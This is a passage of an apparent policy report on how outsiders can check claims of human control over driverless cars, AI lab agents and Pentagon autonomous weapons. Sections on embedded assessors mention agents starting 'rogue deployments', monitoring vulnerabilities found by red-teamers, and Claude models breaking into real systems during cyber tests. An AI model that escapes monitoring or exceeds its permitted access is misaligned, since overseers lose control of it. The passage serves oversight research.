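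The new reports cover commercial services and rely less on a driver's caution. They should reveal some remote driving, because a remote driver who rescues a stuck car ends an immobilisation. But they will miss successful remote advice, because the definition doesn't count a car as immobilised if it gets moving again on an agent's suggestion. They would also have missed the Austin bus incident, in which the car stopped properly and then drove on.

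### What a comparable figure would specify

A regulator that wanted a comparable figure could write one as an auditable claim. It would need to specify:

- **The event.** Firms should count separately the requests that cars send, the requests that people answer, and the answers that change what the car does. They should also count any help that staff start themselves.
- **The type of help.** Cabin checks, factual questions about the road, approved manoeuvres, suggested paths and remote driving each need their own line.
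- **The miles.** Only miles with nobody at the wheel should count, broken down by city and software version.
- **The consequence of silence.** A request is urgent if the car would otherwise stay in a traffic lane or do something unsafe. Firms should report how long such requests waited, including the slowest.
- **The errors.** Firms should report how often an answer was wrong and how often the software acted on it.
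- **The records.** Someone outside the firm should be able to compare its totals with the logs from the cars and the remote centre.

Firm A could use these counts to show that most of its requests were trivial, and Firm B could not use a low total to obscure serious ones. The counts would also address May Mobility's objection about comparability. Trade secrets would remain a concern, but a regulator could publish quarterly totals and keep the individual requests confidential.

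Errors would be the hardest part, because somebody has to work out the right answer afterwards. Waymo already does some of this work. It measures its agents by "correctness and handling time", checks samples of their answers and trains them on recordings of real events. A regulator could use such recordings, including some of school buses, in a seeded test, as long as no car acted on the agents' replies.

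### What regulators and Congress have done since

No federal standards governed remote assistance when Markey published the findings. He asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices. NHTSA's November query is narrower, covering one firm and one kind of violation. Markey also announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and connection delays, and would require "robust reporting". The reporting requirement would do the most to help outsiders check the firms' claims, provided the bill defined what firms must count.

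The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Some of these requirements take effect in stages. Firms that use remote drivers must tell the state which tasks those drivers may perform and in what circumstances. The state accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines.

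Police in California can also issue a notice to the firm when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the firm must pass the notice to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The Assembly's paper notes that the police don't have to send the state a copy, and that it is unclear how they could confirm that the firm had passed the notice on.

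## Audits and assessors inside companies

California could send someone to search a driverless-car firm's files to find out whether the firm had passed on every police notice. Logs and disclosures contain what a developer decided to record or publish, but an auditor can choose what to look at. A developer that doesn't know which week of approvals an auditor will ask for has to keep all its approval records in order.

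An audit's value depends partly on who selects and pays the auditor, because an auditor who relies on the developer for the next contract has a reason to avoid damaging findings. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic, when announcing the agreement, said pooled or government funding would be better.

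Access to a company matters because a promise of human control is mostly about what the company does with its model. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. One example is whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, which nobody can learn by testing the finished model.

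Access also lets an auditor compare public statements with private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was more confident than the private one, though not false.

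An auditor must also be free to choose samples, because 50 approvals picked by the developer are evidence only about those 50. The auditor must also be able to publish unfavorable findings. In May, for example, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

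### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with access to a developer similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic does not pay METR.

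A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
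| Staff and time | Six people; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and from their use in its research | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Whether models subvert human control during training, testing and internal use |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk team | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Within agreed rules |
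| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| What the assessor may reveal about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected the conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work |

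Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's description supports that argument for its own pilot.

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that nobody supervised an agent that OpenAI runs only for its own staff, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. When a promise concerns human control inside the company, this restriction may matter more than the redactions.

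Anthropic's terms have had one full trial. METR finished its work on 29 October and published the result a week later, so any delay was short. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help rival developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on its judgment, but they cannot repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

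These terms are still better than the ones METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that scores independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

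| Score | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The developer or the host, but not the agent |
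| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Only someone who falsified a record before it was sealed |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because one failure is enough to ruin an audit. An auditor under the developer's control may approve whatever the developer claims, and even a fully independent auditor can be fooled by altered records. On the control scale, the Pentagon's senior review of its own weapons would score 1, because the reviewers work for the department whose weapons they review.

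The technology scale is the least familiar. It matters because auditors increasingly use AI models to read logs, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose an agent misses a fraction *p* of faults, an AI auditor misses the same fraction, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss a given fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults (*p*) and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.44, this rises to about 5 per cent, so the auditor misses half of the faults that the agent misses. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little, because *n* of them are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.44, nine are equivalent to about two. Ghanem and Al-Bander took that value of ρ from an earlier study of nine AI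 judges from seven model families. Those judges rated generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI has enough published terms to grade:

- **Control: 2.** Transluce is a separate organisation and takes no payment, which is better than the rubric's description of a 2. But OpenAI approves its staff and decides what else they may see, so it lacks the enforceable access that a 3 requires.
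- **Technology: 1 at most, for any work that AI does.** Transluce may use some of its own tools, but it has not said which models will help to read the transcripts. The protocol caps the score at 1 when this is unknown. A person who rechecks a transcript without AI would score 3 for that check.
- **Evidence: 1.** The transcripts come from OpenAI's systems, and the published terms mention no outside party that holds sealed copies.

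The overall grade is therefore 1. Naming the models wouldn't raise it, because the evidence would still score 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that high-risk systems score at least 2 on every scale, and OpenAI would have to start sealing its records with an outsider to meet that standard. METR's evidence at Anthropic has the same weakness. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR used free model access from Anthropic mainly to analyse data. If the analysis ran on Claude, it partly relied on the model family under assessment.

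The protocol is more useful for finding an audit's weakest point than for predicting how many faults it will catch. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit with a second agent from the same model family would find 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the inputs themselves, and other plausible inputs give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The control scale also gives an awkward score of 3 to the *notified bodies* that certify some products under EU law, although the AI Act lets a provider choose which notified body assesses it.

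The grade also doesn't reflect how much the auditor can see and publish. Transluce's grade would stay the same if OpenAI lifted its ban on results about internal-only models. Wider access doesn't guarantee a better report, either. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) gave an AI auditor data from inside another model. The auditor cited far more evidence, but reviewers' scores for how well the policy text supported its claims fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5. Both models were very small, so the result is a warning about method and doesn't show what current auditing tools can do.

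### What assessors have published about human oversight

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the published work that comes closest to checking human control inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down.

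This concerns whether people can find and stop agents, not whether they approve what agents do. According to a passage quoted in *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the full report also excluded "all forms of indirect undermining of human control". The report focused on how close agents were to taking over directly and quickly, so it presumably would not cover a gradual decline in how carefully staff check their agents' work.

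METR has also attacked the companies' monitoring systems to look for weaknesses, and its *Updates* lists two such exercises. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

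These results would contradict a claim that a company's monitoring catches everything, but they are not evidence that any agent exploited the gaps. They also concern people on the loop. Some of the monitoring described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs "offline", after an agent has acted, so people can learn about an action from it but cannot refuse the action. The report also covers reviews of code changes and controls that block actions. To check a claim that staff approve what agents do, an assessor would need to compare a sample of actions with the approvals for them.

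### Checking a sample of approvals

Suppose a company's agents took 100,000 actions in a month and the company claims that a person approved every one. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. The company gives the auditor a list of all the actions and can't change it afterwards.
2. The auditor picks 300 of them at random.
3. For each one, the auditor looks for a matching approval in the log of a separate approval server.
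4. The auditor counts the actions that have none.

If the auditor finds no missing approvals, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent are missing overall. The calculation is the same as for seeded tests.

If an auditor samples 300 of a month's 100,000 actions and finds that all 300 had approval, the result can support the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of actions lacked approval, but not the claim that a person approved every action. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 unapproved actions, and if only one action that month lacked approval, the auditor would have a 0.3 per cent chance of picking it. One confirmed unapproved action in the sample would contradict the claim that every action was approved, and would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 per cent.

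A random sample is also a poor way to check rare, serious actions. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's February data, a sample of 300 would include about two. An auditor who wants the same assurance about irreversible actions has to list them separately and draw 300 from that list.

All of this assumes that the company's list is complete. If it omits another 5,000 actions that nobody approved, the true rate is almost 5 per cent, and the auditor would find nothing wrong even after checking all 100,000 entries.

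In August 2026, Anthropic found a gap in its own search for incidents while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside assessor. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and had reported three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

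Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity. The coverage was much better, but the search relied on Claude to judge Claude, which scores badly on the technology scale. An outside assessor could strengthen the result by having people or another company's model recheck a random sample, including some transcripts the initial scan did not flag.

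### Audits of driverless cars

Carmakers in Europe must undergo outside audits. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle there, a national authority has to approve it, usually with help from a testing organisation that the authority has designated. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety and how it analysed possible failures, then test the vehicle. The manufacturer can keep its most sensitive analysis on its own premises but must let the auditors inspect it there.

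EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies a similar process to fully driverless vehicles. It permits remote assistance but not remote driving, so a manufacturer's *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use, must be consistent with that limit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will add licences for companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board, once the government brings that part into force.

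Unlike METR and Transluce, these auditors have a legal basis for refusing approval if a company withholds evidence. They would score close to 3 on the control scale, although manufacturers generally pay for the work. But they mostly examine a design and the processes behind it, before the vehicle goes into service. An approval is good evidence that a car's software is built to keep driving while remote staff advise it, but weak evidence about how often those staff answer wrongly two years later. The public can learn that a vehicle type has approval but normally can't read the audit file.

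For remote assistance, an audit during operation would be more useful. Waymo already checks samples of its agents' answers, but this would score no more than 1 for control because the company does it itself. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of the requests the cars logged, have qualified people answer them again from the same images, and publish the error rate. The company could keep its driving software secret. The auditor would also need to sample urgent requests separately.

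### Whether assessors grow dependent on their hosts

Companies choose their embedded assessors and can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has close personal ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

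Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. The staffing criticism also has some merit, since METR's first assessment at Anthropic involved the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people and about 15 interviews.

The best evidence that assessors depend on the companies they assess comes from METR's own account of its spring pilot with four companies. METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its private information, and it contested relatively few redactions. It wrote that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both choices. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim does little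 harm, but only METR could judge which claims those were.

Money is less of a problem for METR. IT之家 reports that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, and METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it does depend on AI companies for access. METR says they have given it free use of their models, which it relies on for research as well as evaluations.

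METR has continued to disagree with its hosts in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published after moving into Anthropic's offices, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This suggests that embedded assessors do more than endorse what they are shown, though METR might still have written something harsher if it had not needed to be invited back.

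OpenAI has four assessors, which should help if they look at the same things. But all four need OpenAI's permission to continue, so they may hesitate to report the same findings, much as similar AI models miss the same faults. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's promise to report every request that OpenAI declines is probably more useful, because it discourages the company from refusing.

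Another safeguard is to decide in advance what assessors will check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers have made. An assessor who must publish a verdict on a stated claim, such as "a person approved every change that agents made to the monitoring software in October", can less easily leave out an awkward answer. None of these measures stops a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. A legal right of access would prevent that, and legislators would then have to decide who selects the assessors and who pays them.

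## Government reviews of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon reviews its own autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, three of its most senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before anyone may develop or field them. Unlike METR or Transluce, these reviewers can block what they review. But they work for the organisation they are checking, and outsiders see almost nothing of what they decide.

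### Which weapons need senior review

The review covers autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
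- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The second exemption covers guns such as Phalanx. In 2023 the department extended it to networked weapons that defend a base from another location. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reads this as allowing the weapon and its supervisor to be in different places, so that the weapon could keep firing if the network failed. The directive doesn't address that case directly.

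The third exemption was new in 2023. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that "defending" could describe almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. A robot dog that carried supplies could have a cannon and fire on tanks it happened to meet, without senior approval, as long as it did not target people. Since tanks usually have people inside, limiting targets to equipment protects fewer lives than it seems to.

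Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a named area and attacks any tank it recognises there. "Any tank" is too broad to be a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous and needs senior review. If the Army plans for an operator to confirm each tank, nearly the same drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. The exemption therefore depends on how the Army intends to use the drone. Commanders may not drop the confirmation step later without approval, but reviewers can enforce this only if they learn of the change.

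The military service that wants a weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice the service makes the first judgment about whether the weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise, but only when a service asks. The directive calls for a written record of each exemption, before development and again before fielding. An inspector could start with those records, because a weapon that a service wrongly classed as semi-autonomous would never reach the reviewers.

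Some software also never goes through these reviews. The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. A program that picks targets for other units to attack could fall outside the directive unless the Pentagon adopts CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right.

### What the reviewers must verify

A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice.

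| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this |
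| Staying within limits | The weapon is designed to finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else to stop or ask the operator | Tests have assessed how it performs in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections against tampering and hacking are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
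| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Formal development begins only after early design work, so laboratory research and field experiments do not need senior approval. Fielding means any operational use, including the use of a prototype.

The second review is more useful for checking human control because it calls for demonstrations, while the first accepts a design. But the directive sets no threshold, such as a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for each decision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a considered decision to deploy the weapon can be enough human judgment. In Zhao's terms, the review has a policy but no decision rule. The outcome depends on the opinions of three officials, and another three could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

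A later version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. People can disagree about what counts as a substantial difference, especially when engineers retrain a weapon's software every few weeks.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who would have conducted it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Separate parts of the directive still require testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment, but under a waiver, senior officials outside the weapon's own programme no longer have to confirm that these requirements were met.

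### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019, more than six years after the first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to the publication, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions that trigger a review, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The word "required" fits both explanations, since a waiver removes the requirement.

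The first explanation seems more likely, because the automatic guns and missile defences already in service were exempt, and even in 2023 the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. But the 2019 statement doesn't rule out waivers, and the department has since disclosed less.

According to Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, officials told the campaign at a January 2023 briefing that they could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of similar answers later that year. The department would not say whether it had assessed any autonomous weapon and gave no explicit reason. But in August one senior official told DefenseScoop that the process had started, and suggested that the details were classified.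 The 2019 statement is therefore probably out of date.

The silence is consistent with either explanation of the earlier years, because officials could refuse to comment whether their files held no cases or a dozen waivers. It is also hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which presented the revision as part of a commitment to being "a transparent global leader". The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

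Unlike with driverless cars in Europe, the public usually cannot find out even whether an American autonomous weapon has been approved.

### What Congress receives

Congress has used the annual National Defense Authorization Act to demand some of the information the Pentagon won't give reporters. Since the act for 2024, the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it made the change.

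The act for 2025 went further by requiring the defense secretary to send the committees four lists of lethal autonomous weapons every year until 2029: those approved by senior officials, those granted a waiver, those under review and those that failed to win approval. The first two lists must include dates. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces this section under the title *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

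The act for 2026 requires faster notice of waivers. Under AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the secretary must tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days, describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual report.

If the department complies fully, the committees can now distinguish between the two explanations for the 2019 statement, but the public probably can't. Both laws require unclassified documents, with a classified annex if needed, but neither requires anyone to publish them. No public copy of the first annual report, due on 31 December 2025, is readily available, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the report on time.

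The reports also have gaps. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the department need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond its original period. Each annual report after the first covers only the time since the previous one, so a waiver granted in 2026 and still in force in 2029 might appear in only one report. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that the department notify Congress of every extension and give regular updates on waivers with no end date.

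A larger omission is that none of the four lists includes exempt weapons. The secretary also decides which earlier years the first report covers. The law requires reporting on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a phrase that does not appear in the directive, so the department has some freedom over what to include.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Annual reviews will follow, whereas the department previously had to reissue, update or cancel the directive only every ten years. Frequent revision makes sense for fast-moving technology, but anyone who relies on the directive will have to keep checking which edition applies.

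The memorandum behind the order requires the new directive to be consistent with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and of using AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition even if the person approved nothing. The memorandum does not mention the old standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require the Pentagon to drop it, and it keeps commanders responsible for how AI is used. It also orders a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some rules for military AI may be secret.

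A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or local civilians, and that host countries might respond by closing their bases and airspace. If so, an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He did not ask how many weapons had passed, failed or skipped the senior review.

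Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. When NOTUS interviewed the senator the week after the letter, none had arrived.

Public sources don't show whether the Pentagon has met the September deadline. As of early December 2026, no new directive has been publicly reported, which is weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 edition for public release, but the memorandum doesn't require the next one to be public. The defence committees should know whether the directive has changed, since the 30-day notice requirement would apply to any change.

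### Two versions of a law

Congress may write parts of the review into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June. Its provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to Liang. Several other senators had their own proposals, including Adam Schiff, whose *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements.

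The Senate draft would write the existing review into law and add testing criteria. It would also create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers can only predict how it will behave, and the repository would let them compare their predictions with recorded incidents.

Liang and NOTUS differ somewhat on how much the draft settles about human judgment. Liang treats the draft's list of features, such as a means of ending an attack and records of target selection, as an elaboration of the Pentagon's undefined phrase. NOTUS reports that the draft does not detail what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because an inspector could check that an abort control exists and that the weapon keeps records, but the draft leaves open how much a person has to know or decide before an attack.

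The House version is less demanding. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. This could help investigators by linking every decision to a named person. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. If the law required the review but left the waiver in place, it would change little in the most important cases.

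The bill's final wording is also unknown. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its version on 4 June. Lobbyists were still writing to the leaders of both committees about the bill in October, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, has since described the bill as "almost done" in an undated article. No public report confirms that both houses have passed a final text or describes what that text would require for autonomous weapons.

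### The test office

The senior reviewers depend on test results, and the officials who run a weapon's programme have an interest in favourable ones. The Pentagon's main safeguard against this bias is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions.

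Under the directive, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data once they are in use. It approves the test plans for the largest programmes and for others that it oversees. It also evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. It has a seat on the working group but no vote in the senior review. The office is part of the Pentagon, but it is more independent than the programme whose weapon it tests.

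In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Meanwhile, the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

The cuts don't remove any test that the directive requires, since the services carry out much of the testing themselves. But they leave fewer people to question a service's test plan or notice that it omits jamming. This matters especially for human control, because a claim of effective control needs evidence that a tired operator with several drones and a failing radio link can use the abort button in time, not just that the button works on a quiet range. Testing under those conditions costs more, and programme managers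 in a hurry have reason to skip it.

### Speed, secrecy and the critics

The administration argues for faster approval partly by pointing to its rivals. The White House memorandum asserts that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on the technology could be outdated within six months.

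Other Pentagon approvals are under the same pressure. A November memo was meant to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its planners wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

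A unit under attack by drones may be safer with an imperfect defence now than with a well-tested one next year, and the waiver exists for such emergencies. But it is not clear that the senior review causes delay. If the 2019 statement was accurate, the review had not delayed any weapon in its first six years. It might have discouraged some proposals. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 edition didn't explain how to start a review. The 2023 edition added a flow chart and the working group, and Scharre and other experts thought these made approval easier to get.

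Some critics say the review was never much of a restraint. Wareham told Breaking Defense that the directive "facilitates" American development of autonomous weapons and does nothing to curb their spread. Gallego's letter makes a different objection, and treats the existing procedures as rigorous and worth keeping. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, though he thinks Congress could help by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

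Horowitz may well be right about reliability, but the military's interest in it protects accuracy more than it protects human judgment. A weapon can reliably hit what its software selects while giving its operator no real chance to object.

If the department announced that a particular drone had passed senior review as an autonomous weapon, an enemy would learn that jamming the radio link might not stop it. This is the best argument for the department's secrecy, though the department hasn't made it publicly. It is a good reason to withhold names and technical details, but it doesn't explain why the department can't say how many weapons it has reviewed.

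### What the Pentagon could publish

The annual reports to Congress already contain the lists, so the Pentagon could publish totals at almost no cost. The most useful would be running totals since 2012:

- weapons submitted for each of the two reviews, with the numbers approved, refused, withdrawn and sent back for changes;
- waivers granted, how many remain in force, and the longest;
- exemptions, counted separately for each of the four groups;
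- approved weapons that needed a new review after a change;
- the typical time from submission to decision.

The figures up to March 2019 would show which explanation of that year's statement was right. A count of zero for both reviews and waivers would support the first explanation, while even one waiver would show that the second was at least partly true. The review times would also help the department, because they could show whether the review is the bottleneck that its critics inside government describe.

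Very small totals could reveal which weapon had passed review. If the count rose from zero to one just after a well-known drone finished its trials, an enemy could guess that the drone had passed. The department could avoid this by publishing a year late or by reporting "fewer than five". It could also explain how the reviewers would apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to two or three hypothetical weapons. Outsiders would learn more about the standard from these examples than from any total, and the department would disclose nothing about a real system.

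Totals of approvals and refusals would be hard to interpret, because a record of 20 approvals and no refusals might mean that the reviewers approve everything, or that the services withdraw weak proposals before a decision. The department would also be counting its own decisions. Its inspector general, or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could take a random sample of armed drones from purchasing records and look for an approval, a waiver or a written exemption for each. A weapon with none of the three would contradict a claim that the process covers everything. For exempted weapons, the inspectors could check whether the software lacks a mode for choosing its own targets. Only records of individual attacks could show whether troops then used a weapon as the reviewers expected.

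## Incident reports and how to test them

An *incident report* is a developer's account of one harmful or alarming event, usually sent to a regulator because a law requires it. It can give outsiders a record they would not otherwise get.

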